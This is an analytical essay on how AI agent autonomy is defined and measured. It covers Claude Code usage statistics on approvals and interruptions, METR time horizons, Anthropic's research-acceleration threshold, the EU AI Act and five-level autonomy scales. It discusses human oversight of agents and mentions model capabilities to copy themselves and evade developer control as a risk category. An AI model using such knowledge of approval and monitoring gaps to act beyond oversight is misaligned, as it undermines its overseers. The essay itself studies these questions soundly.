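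Even when each autonomy level is described, the numbers may not be safe to calculate with. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a 1-to-5 autonomy score as one input to a mathematical model of agent risk. At level 1 every action requires explicit approval, at level 3 a person reviews the logs daily, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions. These descriptions should help assessors agree on a score, but they don't show that going from level 1 to level 3 adds as much autonomy as going from level 3 to level 5.

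### How often a person was involved

Anthropic also had Claude answer more concrete questions, such as whether a human was involved in a tool call. It reports that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

Staff who checked Claude's classifications by hand found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. A typical source of this error is a transcript containing the words of someone who is not steering the agent, such as a user whose messages the agent is moderating.

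The 73% is therefore probably too high. If, hypothetically, Claude was wrong about one in ten of the calls in which it identified a human, the true figure would be about 66%. Some of the other 27% may have been supervised, because Claude could answer that it was unable to tell.

In the main text, the 80% figure is the share of calls from agents with any safeguard, including restricted permissions. A footnote describes it as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight, but the bound is loose because an agent with restricted permissions may have no human overseer. The 73% figure is a better starting point for estimating human involvement, though it is also an upper bound.

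Even the upper bound reflects only what Claude could observe. A customer may have staff who review an agent's work after it leaves the API, and Anthropic would have no record of them. Missing these reviewers would make the estimate of human review too low rather than too high, by an unknown amount.

Anthropic found that 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. The difference is plausible, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But its measured size is accurate only if Claude was equally likely to misjudge human involvement in both groups.

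The same mistake presumably lowered some of the autonomy scores, since an agent that seems to have a person directing it will seem less independent. Errors in the scores would be much harder to detect. Staff could check Claude's answer on whether a person was steering the agent, because that question has a right answer. But if Claude gave an action a 6 and a staff member would have given it a 5, they have no rule for deciding which score is wrong.

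### Turn duration, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic made some of its measurements without an assessor. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it measured what happened in them directly. Two analysts with the same logs should get the same figures, though they may still disagree about what the figures imply for autonomy.

One measure is turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

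Duration depends on a model's speed as well as its independence. A faster model can do the same work in less time and will look less autonomous, and Anthropic sells a mode that generates output 2.5 times faster. Duration also doesn't show whether the user was watching or what Claude was doing, so forty minutes of reading files counts the same as forty minutes of changing a live database.

jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured whole Claude Code sessions in its own data and found a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The 94-minute figure is about twice Anthropic's, but a session can contain many turns. Neither figure is comparable with METR's time horizon, which measures task difficulty.

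The auto-approval rate is closer to the definition of autonomy as acting without human approval. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750. But the rate doesn't measure how closely users supervise the agent, since they can click "approve" without reading, or turn approvals off and still watch the screen.

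Interruptions partly measure that attention. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. However, a low rate could mean that the agent is working well, that the user has already approved each step, or that the user isn't watching. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 7% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, users stopped Claude because they already had enough help to continue on their own.

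The interruption rate also omits the agent's own pauses. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Experienced users thus use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to users monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance. It also suggests that they may attempt harder tasks. Under either explanation, it isn't obvious whether experienced users give the agent more autonomy overall. A single score would hide this uncertainty, while separate figures for approvals and interruptions at least show what changed.

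### Autonomy in Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic also scores autonomy in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, but there it means the degree to which users delegate decision-making to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than 1 to 10. *Economic primitives*, the January report, introduced this measure (Anthropic, 2026). Asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French scores low because Claude has few decisions to make, even though it does all the work.

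An automated service that translates thousands of documents overnight would score low for the same reason. It could well score high on the February study's scale, since nobody is involved while it runs. This difference affects the results, because a person can read every reply in a chat and still leave Claude a lot to decide. In the January report, people chatting with Claude gave it more autonomy on average than API customers did, although API requests were twice as likely to hand over a task with minimal back-and-forth (64% against 32%).

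Anthropic tested whether the January measures were "directionally accurate", a modest standard. For chats, it compared Claude's classifications with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. Claude's autonomy ratings improved substantially when it reasoned in writing before answering. More elaborate instructions did not always help, and for some measures, including task success, a simple classifier matched human ratings better than a complex one. Longer criteria for autonomy may therefore not improve agreement with human ratings, so the extra detail is worth testing.

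The scores do not differ much between uses of Claude. The average over almost a million conversations was 3.4, and Anthropic gives 3.5 for both software development and personal life management. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that users were granting Claude more autonomy, and that the change was statistically significant. According to PPC Land, the average had risen from 3.38 to 3.41. With samples of a million conversations, a change this small can be statistically significant without mattering for risk assessment.

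Comparisons between products are more informative. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than those in its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more when asking for the same kinds of work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Among conversations that used Claude's Sonnet model, the gap was still 0.26 points, which supports the view that autonomy depends on the deployment as well as the model.

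### Other meanings and narrower questions

Other researchers who use AI models to score autonomy define it differently. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an agent scores 5 out of 5 if it completes a workflow without unnecessary steering, and asking an essential question does not lower its score. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for auditing agents for harmful behaviour, scores from 0 to 100 how far an agent "went the extra mile" beyond its instructions. The agent that sends meeting reminders would probably score very high on the first scale and very low on the second.

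*ANCHOR* does give its AI assessor a reference point. The instructions assign a score of around 50 to an agent that builds an entire cryptocurrency system when a user asks it to set up a secure money transfer. A shared example like this could have brought Ana's and Ben's scores closer together, but one example leaves most of a 100-point scale undefined.

A more promising approach is to ask the model narrower questions. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to score AI products on eight features that bear on autonomy, based on the products' documentation, and averaged the results. Claude Code scored 0.900 out of 1, and Claude's chat product scored 0.312. The paper also published each feature's score with its supporting evidence, so critics can dispute each one separately. But the index measures what a configuration permits, which may differ greatly from what happens in practice. For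 example, newer Claude Code users kept at least some manual approval in about four out of five sessions, despite its high score.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses narrower questions to study actual use. For each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. These percentages are more informative than a score of 6 out of 10, and a reviewer could in principle check every attribution against the transcript.

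Checking the classifiers against human labels is difficult in practice, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Anthropic instead reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions. A classifier must also identify which decisions are meaningful, and a simple share of decisions gives choosing a file format the same weight as deleting a customer's data.

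## Autonomy thresholds in company safety policies and EU law

Anthropic uses Claude's autonomy scores for agents' actions only for research, so a score of 8 rather than 7 has no effect on a customer. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can acquire extra legal duties partly because of its model's "level of autonomy", but the Act has no test for determining that level. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also set thresholds, though these now concern how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy includes a numerical test, but people who applied it in 2026 still came to different answers.

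### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Software that doesn't meet the definition isn't subject to the Act's rules for AI systems, but the article doesn't name any levels of autonomy.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require only a minimum level of autonomy. They exclude systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention", but any system with "some reasonable degree of independence of actions" meets this condition. A program that needs a person to type in its input still qualifies as autonomous if it generates the output by itself. A spam filter and an agent that runs a company's servers overnight therefore both meet the condition.

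"Reasonable" is vague, but this probably causes few disputes, because little software that anyone would call AI is close to this threshold. The guidelines' more difficult exclusions, such as programs that only speed up mathematical optimisation, depend mostly on how much a system can infer from its input.

The Commission's explanation combines the two families of definition from the first section. It quotes a recital of the Act that refers both to "independence of actions from human involvement", which describes what a system does in use, and to "capabilities to operate without human intervention", which describes what it could do. Almost every AI system has a little of each, so the difference hardly matters when a system only has to meet a minimum level of autonomy, but it matters a great deal when someone has to decide how autonomous the system is.

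General-purpose models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may have to decide whether such a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. A model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or if the Commission designates it after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. In either case, the developer must then evaluate the model, mitigate its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

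The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computation. Autonomy appears in point (e), alongside benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, which also leaves the weight of each unspecified. The European Commission's guidance on agents says that factors like the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, but developers have no scale for checking whether their next model will be autonomous enough to tip the decision.

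The training threshold is easier to apply consistently, because two assessors with the same training records should agree on whether a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But its validity is doubtful, since computation is an input to training and a model can become more dangerous without using more of it. Another criterion in the law may be closer to the risk, but each assessor has to interpret it.

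It is also unclear what a *model's* level of autonomy would be, since autonomy depends on the deployment. The Commission could rate the most autonomous deployment it knows of, the typical one, or what the model can do unaided. The last reading best fits the other items listed in point (e), but it makes "autonomy" mean capability, so a developer couldn't lower its model's level by requiring customers to keep a person in charge.

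The need for flexibility is a reason to keep autonomy levels out of the AI Act, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding and can be revised. Legislators who finished the Act in 2024 could not have foreseen the agents of 2026, and a detailed scale might have aged badly. In its guidelines, the Commission cites the need for flexibility as technology changes and warns against applying the definition of an AI system "mechanically". The guidelines describe no levels, even though they tell providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

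### OpenAI's move away from an autonomy rating

OpenAI initially rated models for autonomy but later dropped the rating. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The first version, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including "model autonomy". OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

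The category covered a model's capabilities to survive and copy itself outside the company's control, to acquire resources, and to improve AI systems. These capabilities need not advance together. For example, a model might be an excellent research engineer but unable to pay for its own servers. A single "autonomy" level would not show which of these capabilities had produced it.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI replaced the category with "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One indicator of this is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. "Long-range autonomy" became a research category, which means OpenAI studies it but has not set a threshold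 for it.

The narrower category is an improvement because it is clear what an assessor should look for. But assessors can't directly observe whether a model meets the "High" threshold. They have to compare what the model does for researchers now with what hypothetical human assistants would have done for them. One assessor may imagine an assistant who needs a week to learn the codebase, while another imagines one who already knows it.

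### Asking the researchers

An obvious way to estimate such an effect is to ask the people who use the models. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, using an internal survey of model use in its argument about the risks from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey results provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", and objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

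Larger samples and better questions would solve some of these problems. Calibration is harder to fix, because a researcher who has used a model every day for a year has no recent experience of working without it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out a further difficulty for outsiders: the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself, of which Anthropic published only a summary.

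### METR's time horizon as a measured alternative

METR's time horizons rely on test results instead of opinions. To compute one, METR has skilled professionals attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If $p$ is that chance, $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve can be written as

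$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an imaginary agent with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only one hour, and a policy that set a limit of "two hours" would have to state the success rate.

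The curve also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a bit more than tripled each year. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks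 that take a person about a working week. The horizon is now reported to be doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

These figures are more reproducible than a survey, but they also involve judgment. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from about 17 to 92 hours, which is tolerable for a forecaster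 interested in the trend but not for a rule that applies at exactly 40 hours.

Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's 1-to-10 scores have the same problem of unequal steps, but no one had the data to detect it there.

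The choice of tasks matters too. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers may not be able to judge well what to work on over a single day.

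Even with a perfect set of tasks, the horizon would measure capability, not autonomy. METR runs the model in its own software, where nobody has to approve the agent's commands, so the result doesn't change when a company adds or removes an approval step. The horizon does give a rough idea of how much work a company could usefully leave to an agent.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it in the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly attributable to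 AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

This threshold is for acceleration, and autonomy is at most one factor in it. A laboratory could double its pace while its researchers approved every command their agents ran, or it could leave its agents unsupervised overnight and get nothing useful from them.

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but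 would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

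Anthropic's position changed over the same months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows its statements in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside view of the models Anthropic had in July and agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

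| Date in 2026 | Document | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, but "plausible" that the true figure is higher |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | "Plausible" that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold |
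| 6 November | Cotra's article | The company appears to have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, going by expected progress |

In its statement of 10 November, Anthropic said it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

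### Judgment under a written criterion

The written criterion helped because it included a number. METR could use a figure from the private August report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the criterion had been only that acceleration was "high", METR and Anthropic could have disagreed without anyone being able to tell by how much.

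Still, 1.97 is below 2, though the uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 gap. The two conditions, as Cotra gives them, do not specify how sure Anthropic has to be. If it needs a central estimate above 2, the August answer was no, but if a substantial chance of exceeding 2 is enough, the answer was arguably yes, since the company itself thought this plausible. The second reading seems better because an early warning is of little use if it comes only after the doubt is gone.

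The policy refers to overall capabilities, while most of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. On the benchmark index alone, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An assessor who preferred the 1.4 estimate would have concluded from largely the same data that the threshold had not been met.

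The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its estimate of the acceleration is too low. The estimate is too high if progress was faster during an earlier period without much help from AI.

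People also use "speed-up" for quite different quantities. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, which sounds impossible to reconcile with a company-wide figure of 2. Her rough calculation shows how both could be true:

1. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better methods. If each accounts for half of the usual growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
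2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a simple economic model, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

The match with the staff's 12 is not strong evidence, because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions and such self-reports can be unreliable. But the calculation shows that a threshold of "twice as fast" would be far weaker if an assessor applied it to researchers' productivity instead of to capabilities.

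The phrase "observe or expect" covers both observations and forecasts. Including forecasts is sensible, because no one can measure a doubling over many months until those months have passed. But people with the same data can forecast differently, and the company that would face any consequences of crossing the threshold also decided when its forecast was firm enough to count.

The same organisation gave opposite answers on consecutive days, in its system card of 9 November and its filing of 10 November. Zinner points out that both can be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. This is another example of the unit-of-assessment problem, and a reader who saw only one of the documents could easily be misled.

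Finally, the assessors had different evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single jump in capability and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's internal models make that interpretation untenable. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can apply the same criterion to the public benchmark scores, but they cannot check the judgment METR reached using the rest of the evidence.

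## Five levels based on the user's role, and the 2025 AI Agent Index

The five-level scale of Feng and colleagues classifies an agent by its user's role. The user is an operator at level 1 (L1), a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5. If a company makes its agent ask permission before every command, the agent can move from near the top of the scale to the bottom, while METR's time horizon for the agent's model stays the same. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 commercial products, and the TrustX framework uses it to help companies decide which controls their own agents need.

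### Who plans, who decides and how the user can intervene

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent.

| User's role | Who plans | Who decides | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user; the agent acts only when called on or after approval | Controls the whole workflow |
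| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, each on their own tasks | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over at any time |
| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | The agent, after asking for preferences and expertise | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4, approver | The agent | The agent, except where it needs approval | Approves or rejects actions, supplies passwords, resolves problems the agent can't |
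| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate each level with the same request, in which a user asks an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At L1 the user decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and the user may keep the data analysis for themselves. At L3 the agent does the research but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore more deeply. At L4 the agent chooses its own sources and datasets, and contacts the user when it reaches a login page or needs an access key. At L5 the agent delivers a finished report.

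The level names "consultant" and "collaborator" can mislead because the scale of Morris and colleagues also uses them. According to Lassiter and Bent, that scale puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of their order here, and uses both names for the AI's role rather than the user's. A risk assessment that gives only "consultant level" could therefore refer to either scale.

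Neighbouring levels can also look alike in practice. Before writing the report, an L3 agent might ask the user what the report should look like, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both wait for an answer, so an assessor has to judge whether the question was open enough to count as consultation. Many agents presumably ask both kinds of question in one session, and Feng and colleagues give no rule for how many open questions make an agent L3.

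An L4 agent also needs approval for "consequential" actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these may be hard to identify. People find this hard too. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Any two of them agreed 63% to 69% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, was 0.44, and rose to only 0.54 when the choice was between acting and not acting. The annotators judged what an agent ought to do rather than its level, but an assessor who checks whether an agent seeks approval for every consequential action has to make much the same judgment.

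### Autonomy as a design decision

The example above is also Feng and colleagues' main support for treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Although it is a thought experiment, it shows that autonomy can change while capability stays the same, since only the user's role differs from level to level.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives two systems in use at ExxonMobil separate ratings for what each can do (C1 to C5) and what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but a person approves consequential actions (A3) because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The company could run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without changing its capability rating.

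The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could complete analytical tasks and act on the results (C3), but the company restricts it to giving advice (A2). Engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues, however, do not treat capability and autonomy as fully independent. In their scheme, capability limits the permitted autonomy, so a C1 system may operate only at A1, where a person calls on it for each task. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which does sums in the background all day, would break this rule. The limit may be sensible advice about what to allow, but it would be a bad rule for classification, because companies do sometimes leave weak systems unsupervised and an assessor needs to be able to record that.

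The ExxonMobil paper also criticises the five user roles for lacking a procedure to assess capability or the consequences of giving an agent more autonomy. Its own levels are meant to let different reviewers reach consistent conclusions, but the paper leaves the question of how much their judgments vary to future work.

### Autonomy certificates

If autonomy is a design decision, developers need a way to tell others what they decided. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the maximum level at which an agent may operate. A third party, such as a government institute or METR, would issue it.

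The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party would then run its own private tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, so a developer who gave the agent access to a new database would have to renew it. This limit is a strength of the proposal because it defines what is being assessed before anyone chooses a level.

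Certificates could help other developers decide which agents to combine. If every agent in a system is L1, they will all wait for instructions, and if every agent is L5, people may struggle to steer or audit them. An auditor could also focus on what matters at each level, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5, or how an L2 agent decides when to ask for feedback.

Feng and colleagues also give an example of why a certificate is a limited measure of risk. In it, an L5 agent can earn money on its own, while an L4 agent can do so only after a user clicks "approve". In a safety test that allows no help, only the first agent would count as capable, but in practice their risks are similar. By the same reasoning, certifying an agent at L4 instead of L5 may do little to make it safer if its user approves everything.

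### Testing an agent with a helper

To check an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help. They consider reading an agent's code useful only as a preliminary check, because it does not capture how the agent and user interact. The test has three steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all the main tasks, it is L5.
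2. If it falls short, let the helper give approvals and rejections, as at L4. If that isn't enough, add L3 consultation, and continue adding involvement until the agent reaches the success rate.
3. Use a log of the helper's involvement to choose the level.

Feng and colleagues offer this as an early idea and report no trial of it. But the least help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. A reliable agent that a company has set to ask permission before every command would stall in the first round, then succeed in the second once someone kept clicking "approve". It would then look like L4, although Feng and colleagues use an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy. A careful reading of the log in step 3 might correct this.

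An unreliable agent whose only control is an off-switch is harder to classify. It is L5 by design, but it would fail the first round, and a helper would have no way to become more involved. The result also depends on the pass mark. Raising it from 80% to 95% could lower an agent's level without any change to the agent.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an evaluation measure how much involvement an agent requests, which fits their definition better. An assessor could run the agent with its actual settings and record what it asks for and what the user can stop or change. A low success rate would then be a separate finding about capability.

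### How the 2025 AI Agent Index rated products

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information about each of 30 products, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The entries describe the products as of 31 December 2025 and draw on public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. The annotators opened accounts where they could to look at the interfaces, but they did not use assisted evaluation or run experiments on how the agents behaved.

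Documents are a reasonable source when the definition concerns how a developer designed an agent. But they can be incomplete. Of the 1,350 entries, 227 have no information, although most of these gaps concern safety or how agents interact with other systems. Documents also can't show whether users read what they approve.

Seven authors did the annotation, each handling certain categories of fields instead of whole products. This should make the levels more comparable, since the same person can apply one standard across products. The exception was the Chinese agents, where one annotator led the work. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team revised its instructions after calibration exercises. The team then used GPT-5.2 to search for possible errors, which people checked. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

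For platforms, the annotators assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. This is a cautious choice, but the most capable agent is not necessarily the most autonomous. For example, a customer might build a sophisticated research agent that reports to an analyst at each step, and a simple one that answers every incoming email unsupervised.

The Index required products to have at least "intermediate autonomy" on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, meaning that they can perform most tasks independently but rely on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues equate this with L2, where the user and agent plan and work together, but the definition sounds more like L3 or L4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level also describes what a system can do, so a capable agent could meet it even in a deployment that limits it to L1.

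### Ratings given as ranges

Most of the products received a range of levels instead of a single level.

| Product | Level | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | The user's settings, from plan mode to automatic approval |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | What the user asks for; sensitive steps such as checkout need approval |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | L4–L5 | Not explained |
| HubSpot's Breeze agents | L1–L3 in design, L5 when deployed | Whether someone is building the agent or it is running on automatic triggers |

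A risk assessor should prepare for the highest level in a range. If Claude Code is rated L1–L4, the assessor should assume that an employee may let it edit files and run commands without approving each step. The lowest level shows that stricter use is possible, so the company could require it.

The range doesn't show how often people use each setting, which one is the default, or who can change it. Anthropic's February study found that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but the rating would be L1–L4 whether people used it in 2% of sessions or 98%. An assessor who needs to know what happens in one company has to check its settings and logs.

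Ranges can also arise for different reasons. Claude Code's range comes mainly from its settings, so an assessor who knows the settings can narrow it. But Staufer and colleagues give "deep research", a single mode within a chat product, a range of L3–L5. Perhaps its behaviour changes from task to task, or perhaps the documentation did not allow the annotators to choose a single level. More evidence would help only in the second case, and an assessor can't tell from the range alone which case applies.

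The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) gives HubSpot two ratings. L1–L3 applies to the AI assistance a user gets while building an agent, and L5 applies to the finished agent when a database change triggers it. The Index is right to report them separately, because a combined "L1–L5" would cover all five levels. HubSpot's agents need approval for their actions by default, but an agent with an automatic trigger can run without approval.

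Automatic triggers also complicate the definition of a user, because no one makes an initial request when a database change starts the agent. The user could be the employee who configured the agent, who may have had plenty of control at the time, or the colleague whose edit triggered it, who may not know it exists.

The Index's other fields are often more useful than its levels. According to the entry for Claude Code, the agent needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the directory where it started, and the user can stop it at any time. Both statements are much closer to what a risk assessor needs than "L1–L4", and an engineer can check them in a few minutes.

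### What the 37 discrepancies show

Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries (2.7%), which they resolved by discussion. This low rate is weak evidence of agreement on the autonomy levels, because many of the 45 fields, such as a product's name, website and price, leave little room for dispute. The paper gives no separate figure for the autonomy field. If the discrepancies were spread evenly across the fields, fewer than one would concern autonomy, but if they were concentrated in the fields that require most judgment, they could in principle include all 30 autonomy entries.

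The 2025 AI Agent Index does not say whether the second annotator chose a level before seeing the first one's answer. Someone who reviews an entry is likely to accept it unless it seems clearly wrong, and L1–L4 is hard to call wrong because it covers four of the five levels. To test agreement, two people would need to rate the same products separately, with a rule for deciding whether ranges such as L1–L4 and L2–L4 count as agreement.

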